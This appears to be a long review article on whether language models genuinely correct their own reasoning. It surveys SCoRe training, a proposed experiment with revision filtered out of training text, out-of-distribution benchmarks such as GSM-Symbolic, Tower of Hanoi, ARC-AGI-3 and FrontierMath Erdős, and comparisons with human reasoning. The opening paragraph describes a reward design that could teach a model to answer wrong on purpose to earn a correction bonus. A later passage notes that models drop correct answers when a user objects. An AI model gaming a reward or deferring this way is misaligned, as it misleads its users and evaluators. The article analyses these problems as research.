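Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, spoiling a right one subtracts α, and no change in correctness adds nothing. This could teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. If α is 2 and the rewards are added up over both answers, two right answers earn 2 points, but a wrong one followed by a right one earns 3. The model evidently didn't learn to do this, because its first answers also improved.

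Before SCoRe training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's score by 11.2 points. After training, reviewing raised it by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so SCoRe mainly taught the model when not to revise. This is still evidence that the model revised for a reason, since it would have corrected no wrong answers if it had merely stopped changing them. Revision with SCoRe also did better than voting alone, a comparison that most studies of self-review omit. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among independent answers raised the score by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as revisions raised it by 10.5.

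*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference between training by imitation and training by reward. Imitation makes a whole text more probable without separating a good decision to try again from a good second try, whereas reinforcement learning can credit the decision itself. As evidence, the paper cites Kang and colleagues, who varied the share of training examples in which reflection corrected a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 5.0% of wrong candidate answers when no examples showed such a correction, 5.8% when half did, and 5.3% when all did.

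The explanation can't hold in general, because Ye and colleagues' models learned to correct mistakes by imitation alone. Their training started from scratch, included only one kind of mistake, and marked each one immediately, and these differences might matter. Fine-tuning a finished model on long, messy traces gives it much less guidance.

Developers continue to combine the two methods. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) assumes that rewarding results doesn't by itself teach an agent to reflect on a completed attempt, so it first supplies examples written by DeepSeek-V4. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains agents on their own reflections instead. It points out that an outcome reward doesn't identify which assumption was mistaken, and that when every attempt in a group fails, there is no contrast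 to learn from.

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve models' reflections on their failures rather than their performance on a particular task. The reflections became shorter and less repetitive, but the training barely changed scores on general benchmarks. One model trained on Countdown, for example, gained 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 on MATH.

### Copying or learning a procedure

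These studies could mean that models copy revision from human text. They would learn that "wait" often follows a calculation, that a new attempt often follows "wait", and which corrections usually follow particular well-known mistakes. The studies could also mean that models learn a procedure from the same text, in which they check a line against what it should follow from and change it if the two conflict.

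The copying explanation accounts for the stage direction in DeepSeek's output, the small benefit of fine-tuning on corrective examples, and the fact that OLMo-2 learned to acknowledge its own errors faster than it learned to fix them. It explains the successes on new problems less well. Ye and colleagues' models corrected solutions that nobody had written, and SCoRe's model became much better at leaving its correct answers unchanged.

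The studies also suggest that different parts of revision are learned in different ways. Ye and colleagues' models developed a signal of their errors after training on correct solutions alone, but they needed examples or extensive retraining to act on it well. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Llama picked up the habit of checking from examples with wrong answers, and the reward made the habit useful. A model may therefore copy when and how people check while relying on what it has learned about the subject for the content of the check. Even if the timing and form of checking are imitation, the correction still depends on the particular error.

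A capacity learned from examples can still count as reflective revision, though a sceptic might call it second-hand. The definition concerns what a correction depends on now, not how the system learned to make it. People also learn to revise from examples. A teacher shows a class how to check a subtraction by adding, and the pupils can then check their sums, even though they didn't invent the method. Gilestro uses the contamination test to make the same point about learning in general.

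Where the ability comes from affects how much evidence we need, because a model that has read millions of corrections may have memorised the relevant one. The test therefore has to use mistakes that the training examples don't cover. A pupil who has learned to check subtraction only for borrowing mistakes, and misses a number copied wrongly from the board, hasn't learned to check subtraction in general.

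### An experiment with revision removed

A stronger experiment would combine the text filtering used by Gandhi and colleagues with the training from scratch used by Ye and colleagues. Researchers would start with a large, varied collection of text and remove every passage in which somebody finds and corrects a mistake or changes their mind for a reason. They would pretrain a model on the rest, then use reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, with prompts that don't mention checking.

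Researchers would plant errors of a kind absent from both stages of training. For instance, the prompt could give the rules of an invented notation, and the planted line could break one. Each faulty line would have a correct version, so that researchers could compare how often the model changes each. They would score the model on its results, regardless of whether it wrote "wait".

The experiment would need several other models for comparison:

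- **Random removal:** a model whose text lost the same amount of similar material, chosen without regard to revision. It shows how much harm comes just from reading less.
- **Scrambled corrections:** a model whose text keeps the language of revision but attaches it to right and wrong lines equally often. It can learn the wording but not what the wording responds to.
- **A few examples:** a copy of the filtered model that sees a small number of corrections of one kind, such as arithmetic slips, before reinforcement learning.
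- **No reinforcement learning:** a copy of each model from before the reward, to show what the reward added.

| Model | Prediction if models copy revision | Prediction if they learn a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Corrects familiar errors, but changes new faulty lines no more often than their correct twins | Changes new faulty lines more often than their correct twins |
| Scrambled corrections | Does as well on new errors as the random-removal model | Does worse on new errors than the random-removal model |
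| Fully filtered | Doesn't revise | Might not revise, unless the reward is enough to teach it |
| Filtered, with a few examples | Corrects only the kind of error in the examples | Corrects other kinds too |

If the fully filtered model revised, that would be the most dramatic result, because it would have had nothing to copy. If it didn't, the result would fit both readings, since learning a procedure from text also requires the text. The model with a few examples would then be more informative.

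The filtered model could also fail because it never happens to recheck its work usefully during training. Gandhi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. If the filtered model usefully rechecked a line once in a million attempts, 16 attempts at each of 10,000 questions would have only about a 15% chance of producing even one useful recheck.

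Filtering is the biggest practical difficulty. Suppose a trillion tokens of text contain one revision in every 10,000 tokens. That makes 100 million passages, and a filter that catches 99% of them would still leave a million. At 100 tokens each, they would contain 12 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues' set of enriched pages, although spread far more thinly. Deleting "wait" and "mistake" wouldn't be enough, because people also revise in court judgments, scientific replies and novels.

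A thorough filter would also remove much of the best writing about mathematics, science and programming, so the model might fail because it was worse at the subject. Random removal controls for the amount of text but not entirely for its quality. Researchers could address this by comparing the models only on problems that both solve equally well without a planted error. They would also have to pretrain several models, and small models might fail where larger ones would not.

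A small version of the experiment would avoid most of these costs. Ye and colleagues' program already produces text with no revision in it, and some of their models were trained on nothing else. The next step would be to reward those models only for correct answers, then test them with new kinds of error. Neither existing study ran this full experiment. Ye and colleagues added corrections to the text instead, and Gandhi and colleagues filtered only the last 8.3 million tokens of their model's training text.

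The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a similarly structured test of machine consciousness. They would keep an AI system away from human talk about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as surviving the loss of its body. If it grasped these ideas readily or arrived at them by itself, it could not simply be repeating what people say. A chatbot trained on internet text doesn't meet the starting condition for this test or for the filtered-text experiment.

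Revision is easier to test this way than consciousness, because researchers can score the result without interpreting what the system says about itself. A conscious system might fail Schneider and Turner's questions because it has no words for inner experience. But a model doesn't need words for mistakes to replace a wrong line and leave the correct version unchanged.

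## Tests on problems unlike the training data

Developers of commercial models keep their training data secret, so outside researchers can't remove examples of revision from it. Instead, they test models on problems that the data is unlikely to cover. If learned patterns work only within the training distribution, a model should fail on such problems, and rethinking shouldn't help because it would rely on the same patterns.

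### Familiar problems with changed details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. It also tested harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of the latter, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

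The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models. The last two, o1-mini and o1-preview, are early reasoning models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
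| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions barely lowered the strongest models' scores. Gemma's score fell 8 points, possibly because some of the original questions had leaked into its training data. Other researchers argued that the study used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that these drops aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

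The drops caused by irrelevant clauses are far too large for that objection to explain. School problems seldom include a number that doesn't matter, so a model trained on them could easily learn to use every number it sees. Rereading the question should have exposed the mistake, because smaller kiwis still count toward the total. Adding eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause to the prompt often didn't help, although it helped some weaker models a lot.

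A few of the questions are ambiguous, though. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might think the donation was meant to count. Mirzadeh and colleagues also didn't test people on the questions, and misleading content impairs human reasoning too, as the next section describes.

Adding the irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 32, which suggests that longer reasoning can help on altered problems. But o1-mini's score fell by 28.5 points, nearly as much as GPT-4o's, and the models differ in ways other than how long they reason.

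### Puzzles of increasing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made puzzles bigger while keeping their rules the same. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

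The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. At seven or eight disks the reasoning models began to fail, and with more disks their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they also wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they were well under the length limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made no difference.

Thinking longer let the models solve larger puzzles, but only up to a certain size. In Claude's traces on small puzzles, it often found a solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tried wrong solutions before reaching the right one. At this size, the reasoning models clearly beat versions of the same models that answered without a long trace. On the largest puzzles, Claude often settled on a wrong solution early and stuck with it.

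Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had run out of space or had chosen to stop. When he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded. He admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models could have recalled it.

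The token limit can't explain most of the failures. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is enough to solve the puzzle with 12 disks, and he accepts that most models failed well before that. He suggests that they cut their answers short, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, which a decision to stop early wouldn't explain.

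Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version. They point out that the models mostly failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

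*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a four-seat boat, but struggled with five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time by repeating the same two trips. With three seats, the player has to search for one of very few safe sequences. A bigger puzzle is therefore not always harder or less familiar.

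Gemini still began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position.

Uncorrected mistakes could cause such a failure even if the puzzle is still within the training distribution. By LeCun's formula, a player who gets 99% of moves right and never corrects a mistake would complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. Accuracy would seem to collapse even though the player was no worse at any single move. Putting a large disk on a small one is an easy mistake to recognise, so the result is better evidence of weak checking than of an inability to handle new problems.

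### A model that knew two operations

None of these researchers knew what their models had been trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on only short strings of letters transformed by two operations. The models had from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, so LAMP becomes YNZC. The other moves the first letter to the end, so LAMP becomes AMPL. A typical problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

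The models were right 100% of the time on combinations they had seen in training. When they had trained on three of the four possible combinations and were tested on the fourth, they were right 0.01% of the time. Suppose the new combination is to shift each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then do it again. The two shifts add up to 26 places, so LAMP should come back as LAMP. The models got the first step right, YNZC, but then followed a combination they knew and moved the first letter to the end, which gives NZCY.

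Models trained only to replace letters and then move them were tested on moving letters and then replacing them. They wrote their working in the order they had learned, so none of it was correct, but every answer was right because these two operations give the same result in either order. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to make four. This behavior is pattern matching in the narrow sense, and writing out the reasoning did not prevent it.

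Zhao and colleagues easily repaired the failures by training the models further. The models quickly learned the new combination, even though only about 0.015% of the additional training data showed it.

It is hard to draw conclusions about large models from this. A network trained on only two operations is unlikely to learn what "do one thing, then another" means in general, whereas a chatbot's training data describes thousands of procedures. Ye and colleagues' small models, trained on far more varied problems, did generalize to longer ones. Zhao and colleagues' training examples also contained no mistakes or corrections, so their models had no examples of rethinking to learn from.

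Zhao and colleagues did find similar trends when they fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same puzzles. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of puzzles may itself teach a model to expect nothing else. They also offer a theorem, which in simplified form is

error on the test ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how far the test differs from the training data, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that error must rise as Δ does. When there is no overlap, that limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so any possible error is consistent with the theorem.

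### Games with unstated rules

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to be unfamiliar to models of any size. In the first two versions, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the grid pairs with small games that have no instructions on what the keys do or how to win.

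Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at least six levels. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games. They also judged two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. A random player can sometimes get past the first level, but the designers checked that it couldn't win a later one in a million steps.

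Suppose a player presses a key, and a block moves and a bar at the edge of the screen gets shorter. The player guesses that the bar counts the remaining moves. On the next level, the block touches a yellow square and the bar grows. The guess was incomplete, so the player has to work out whether yellow squares always lengthen the bar before planning a route. A player who stuck to the first guess would run out of moves.

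This is close to reflective revision, but it isn't intrinsic self-correction, because the game supplies information from outside. The game shows only what happened, so the player still has to notice that this conflicts with an earlier belief and decide which belief to change.

Members of the public who tried the games together solved every one, although not every player finished every level. In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so 62.7% isn't simply the share of games solved.

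### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features the model's developer designed. Astra's score depended far more on the harness than on how much the model reasoned.

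| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations had already tripled its scores. Some of the earlier low scores may therefore have come from lost information as well as weak reasoning.

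The 99.9% result still shows what Astra can do when it keeps its earlier work. It also contradicts ARC Prize's prediction, made before the launch, that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote one program to model the guards' patrols and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Revising a hypothesis requires this kind of comparison, but ARC Prize doesn't report how often a failed prediction led Astra to change its model of the game.

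### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody has found one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

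Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that Astra scored 3%, or two of the 68 conjectures. Seventeen of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These outside solutions don't count towards any model's score, because they didn't have to stay within the limits on money and time.

Two successes out of 68 is a low score on a very hard test, but even one rules out retrieval of the answer. None of the models Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and the solutions all appeared after that. The results may be newer than the methods, since a proof can combine techniques that mathematicians have used for decades. The models could also run their drafts through Lean and read its error messages, so a success doesn't show that they found their own mistakes without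 help.

### Checking that a problem is new

A problem can be new because its answer didn't exist before, or because it is of an unfamiliar kind. Researchers can use dates to establish the first, as with Erdős's conjectures. To establish the second, they would have to compare the problem with all of the model's training data. Zhao and colleagues accept that they can't measure Δ for commercial models, because nobody outside the companies can see that data.

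Keeping test questions private doesn't ensure that they differ from the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the foundation's older puzzles, using a prompt that contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. It had evidently learned a good deal about this type of puzzle. The foundation suspects that companies have trained models, deliberately or not, on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. A developer could use a model to invent such puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning.

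Somebody could do the same with thousands of invented games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and the published scores can't rule it out. Such practice would make Astra's result less surprising. But if a model learns from practice how to discover the rules of a game it has never seen, and then does so in fewer moves than most people, it has learned a method of investigation. A critic could still call this pattern matching, but the term would then include forming, testing and abandoning hypotheses, so it would no longer be a reason to think that models can't do these things.

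Success on new problems therefore counts against some uses of the label "pattern matching" more than others. It adds to the evidence that models do more than retrieve stored answers. It is also strong evidence against the prediction that models fail whenever a problem is unfamiliar, because ARC Prize designed its games to be unfamiliar and stated its expectation before seeing the results. It doesn't refute the view that models use learned generalisation, or show how far that generalisation reaches. Gilestro argues that critics would make their claim unfalsifiable if they attributed every success to undisclosed training data, but defenders who call a problem new without knowing that data are also guessing.

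Researchers can make better guesses by testing models whose training data is public. They could also train a model on one kind of game in rounds, testing it after each round on a very different kind. If the model improved only at the kind it practised, the practice would have taught it little about investigating games in general.

### Failures that remain

Astra's lower score on the Standard harness shows a weakness in keeping track of its own work. At maximum effort, it scored 98.6% when the software preserved its reasoning and 62.7% when it had to rely on its notes. It could evidently work out the games but didn't always write down what it would need later. More reasoning didn't reliably fix this, since Astra scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning.

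Models that answer without extended reasoning also have trouble with new puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that in March 2026 the latest models of this kind still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest version, whereas reasoning models had made rapid progress on it. This is the opposite of what the strict claim predicts, because extended reasoning helped. However, the foundation suspects that models were trained on similar puzzles, which makes the comparison less reliable.

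The models that failed on problems with irrelevant clauses and long sequences of moves were released in 2024 and 2025. These failures are good evidence about those models, but only new tests could show whether the strongest current models still make the same mistakes. The 51 Erdős conjectures that remained open in late October are little evidence of a limit specific to language models, since no person had solved them either.

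The successes have come where mistakes are easy to detect. A game shows whether a level is complete, and Lean rejects a faulty proof. In April 2026 the foundation argued that reasoning models do well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. Astra has since weakened the claim about knowledge, but games and formal proofs can't test the claim about feedback, because they provide it. A model that misjudges a historical source or relies on a bad principle gets no such feedback and would have to find the fault by itself.

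## Comparisons with human reasoning and self-correction

People sometimes find and correct their own mistakes, so if human thinking is pattern matching, then pattern matching can produce reflection. Critics who argue that models can't reflect because they only match patterns usually assume that people reflect by some other means. Even if people do have an ability beyond pattern matching, these critics still have to show that reflection depends on it and that models lack it.

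### Human thinking as pattern recognition

The idea that people think by recognising patterns is older than language models. Margolis proposed it in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987) as an alternative to theories in which the brain runs something like an algorithm. In his view, people can follow rules because they can recognise patterns, not the other way round. In a review of the book, the psychologist Dominic Massaro explains that the theory's basic building block is "jumping", or settling on an interpretation after taking in only some of the cues.

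Margolis also distinguished intuitive "seeing-that" from analytical "reasoning-why", but he drew no sharp line between them. A person might see that a total looks wrong, then work out why by examining more of the cues. On this account, reflection is slower and more thorough pattern recognition. People also have little insight into how they reach their judgements. Margolis compared them to a baseball pitcher, who can reject the catcher's signal but doesn't know how the catcher chose it. If he is right, people's explanations for changing their minds are weak evidence of what happened, as is a model's "wait, let me check".

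Massaro liked Margolis's book but found a serious weakness in its explanation of mistakes on a well-known logic puzzle. Margolis suggested that people answer a different question, one that makes sense in everyday life. But he could find an everyday situation to justify any answer, so his explanation didn't predict which mistakes people would make.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas defend a similar view with more specific evidence. Nearly all the adults Lupyan tested could define an even number, yet they often mistook numbers like 798 for odd ones. When choosing pictures of triangles, they also left out scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, and some insisted that these weren't really triangles.

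The nonsense-word experiments are meant to show how much pattern matching can achieve. Besides the football report, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used a recent online post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. They replaced most of its content words with nonsense, and OpenAI's o3 turned the result into a question about the food additive MSG in the United States. When they changed one nonsense word to "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef that followed the original closely. That one clue changed o3's interpretation of the whole passage, much as the rest of a sentence can help a person read a blurred word.

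That comparison with human reading is only an analogy. People seem to be worse than models at understanding these passages, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas don't know why. The two researchers also accept that people can reason with rigorous logic, and they attribute this ability largely to tools such as number systems, diagrams and language. Casting out nines, the classroom check on multiplication, is one such tool.

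### Everyday problems for people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on the same 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. Each person answered 55 of the problems. People averaged 71% correct, where guessing would give 50%.

One problem reads: "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." The answer is still "North of", because turning around doesn't change Ali's location. Another version replaces Chicago with a painting. Both people and models did worse on problems about nearby objects like the painting, even though the answer should be just as obvious. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings to mind a map with fixed compass directions, while a painting brings to mind a room, where people think in terms of front and back.

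The table gives people's average accuracy on four types of problem.

| Relation in the problem | Distant landmark, such as a city | Nearby object, such as a painting |
|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 64% | 58% |
| In front, behind, left or right | 75% | 67% |

These figures support only part of the explanation. If a painting makes people think in terms of front and back, it should help them with questions about those directions, but people did better with distant landmarks on those questions too. (Studdiford and Lupyan write the opposite in their discussion, but their own averages contradict it.) Something else may make problems about cities easier.

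Other changes of content had much larger effects. In one problem, coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. The coffee should get colder, and 79% of people chose that answer. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did. People may have assumed that Ali was heating the stew, since a story doesn't usually mention a stove for no reason. If so, they gave a sensible answer to a different question, as Margolis would expect.

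The models' mistakes resembled people's. Across the 22 combinations of problem type and question format, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the answers of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. The resemblance was weaker on individual problems, but it remained after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the word sequences were. This partly answers Massaro's complaint about Margolis, because a model's answers can help predict which problems people will find hard.

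The strongest models were more accurate but matched people less closely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while Gemma 4 12B, which matched people best, scored 61%. However, R1 wrote longer reasoning traces for problems that more people got wrong, so some of the same problems may have been difficult for it even when it solved them.

Studdiford and Lupyan also gave a second group of people some problems twice, including the ones they had got wrong. The odds of a wrong answer on the second attempt were 3.8 times as high for people who had missed the problem the first time. Many of the errors were therefore not just random slips, and people wrote justifications for them. But nobody had told the participants they were wrong or asked them to review their answers, so the result doesn't measure how well they can correct themselves.

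### Switching off parts of the model

To find out why the models resembled people, Studdiford and Lupyan examined their attention heads, the units within each layer that combine information from different parts of the text. (They also call these units "neurons".) They began with a problem such as the one about the painting and made two kinds of small change:

- **A change of relation**, such as "North" to "South", which alters the correct answer.
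- **A change of content**, such as "painting" to "mountain", which doesn't.

They then copied the activity of one head from the altered problem into the model while it processed the original, and measured how much the model's answer changed. A large effect from the "mountain" version meant the head was sensitive to content, while a large effect from the "South" version meant it was sensitive to the abstract relation. The models contained both kinds of head.

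When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the attention heads most sensitive to content, Gemma's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. The researchers found the same result across 15 models and concluded that pattern matching makes the models answer like people.

The conclusion may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out general damage to the models as the cause of the lost resemblance. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage affects everything that follows, and the randomly chosen heads weren't matched for layer. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also hurt the models' accuracy more than the other interventions did, which suggests that general damage caused some of the lost resemblance. The experiment also doesn't show what happens in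 a human brain, where researchers can't run the same test.

### Competence and performance

Many cognitive scientists hold that people also have abstract causal models of the world. Someone with such a model represents "north of" in the same way for a city and a painting, and can reason from causes to effects and from effects back to causes. On this view, people's mistakes are failures of performance (what they do on a particular occasion, with limited time, memory and attention) rather than competence (what their knowledge makes possible). The adults who called 798 odd knew what an even number was but didn't apply the definition reliably.

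Studdiford and Lupyan reply that people's errors are too consistent and predictable to be momentary lapses. This rules out inattention as a full explanation, but other limits on performance could still explain the errors. Most people who know how to do long multiplication would fail every time they tried to multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but many would succeed with pencil and paper.

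Studdiford and Lupyan also concede that a person who says the painting is now to Ali's south can step back and see the mistake. They claim that people rely heavily on content when they answer everyday questions, not that people lack abstract models.

Critics who use this distinction to excuse people's errors have to allow it for models too. Otherwise the same wrong answer would count as a lapse in a person and as proof of incapacity in a machine. The excuse can be tested if its defender names the limit and predicts that the error will disappear when that limit is removed. The limit might be time or memory for a person, or the number of steps a model can write before answering. Most of the models in this study had to reply with only the word or phrase.

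### How people judge their own arguments

Studdiford and Lupyan compared answers but not revisions. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested how people judge their own arguments when they don't recognise them as theirs. In the first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and they could change their own answers.

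For one problem, the researchers had switched the labels, so the other participant's answer and argument were actually the person's own, and the answer shown as the person's own was one they hadn't given. About half of the participants later said they had noticed. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of the arguments for right ones, so they could to some extent tell good arguments from bad.

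The second experiment, with 174 people, included a step much like the self-review tests for language models. People gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, only 23 of 164 people changed their answers at this stage. They changed 17% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The average score across all five problems was 2.9 both before and after. When people later mistook their own arguments for somebody else's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers.

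Models have a similar blind spot for errors in their own text. Mercier and Sperber's theory, which Trouche and colleagues use to interpret the results, suggests why people might have one. It holds that reasoning works best in discussion, where people can save effort by starting with a weak argument and improving it once somebody objects. If so, tests of intrinsic self-correction require models to do something that people are often bad at too.

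The experiments probably exaggerate how critical people become. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, raises the possibility that people who missed the trick weren't paying much attention. Trouche and colleagues had to exclude everyone who noticed it, and those people had done better on the problem. The trick also gave some help to people who had chosen a wrong answer. The right answer was now shown as their own, so they mainly had to choose between two options instead of the original five.

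### How models respond to advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, ran an experiment that would be impossible with people, because people remember their answers. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was the latitude of a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it, and added advice from a second model with a stated accuracy. (The second model didn't exist.)

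Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Seeing the answer provided no new information about the city, but it raised the model's confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, the effect disappeared. As with Trouche and colleagues' participants, the stated source of the answer affected how Gemma judged it.

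Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its first answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, but only 8.8% of its own answers, which were right. It responded to the error rather than simply copying the earlier answer, even though the wrong answer appeared as its own.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other one. If p is the model's confidence and q is the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence as

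p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

In this example, opposing advice should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, so the model should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.6 times the ideal amount. A change that large would lower 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch. When the advice agreed with Gemma, the change was only 1.1 times the ideal amount.

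Kumaran and colleagues compare these results with earlier psychology experiments, though they didn't test any people themselves. In one experiment, people judged which way a field of dots was moving, and their later estimates of the exact direction leaned towards that first judgement. Gemma's tendency to stick to its own answers is similar. Its response to disagreement is less like that of people, who tend to favour information that supports a choice they have already made. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, which would also help explain why models drop correct answers when a user objects.

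### Similar mistakes, different causes

A model that gets the coffee question right and the stew question wrong may still be able to reason about heat, since people who can reason about heat make the same kind of mistake. Similarly, failing at self-review doesn't show that a model can't revise its answers. The people in Trouche and colleagues' second experiment gained nothing from reviewing their answers, but that doesn't show that people never correct themselves for a reason.

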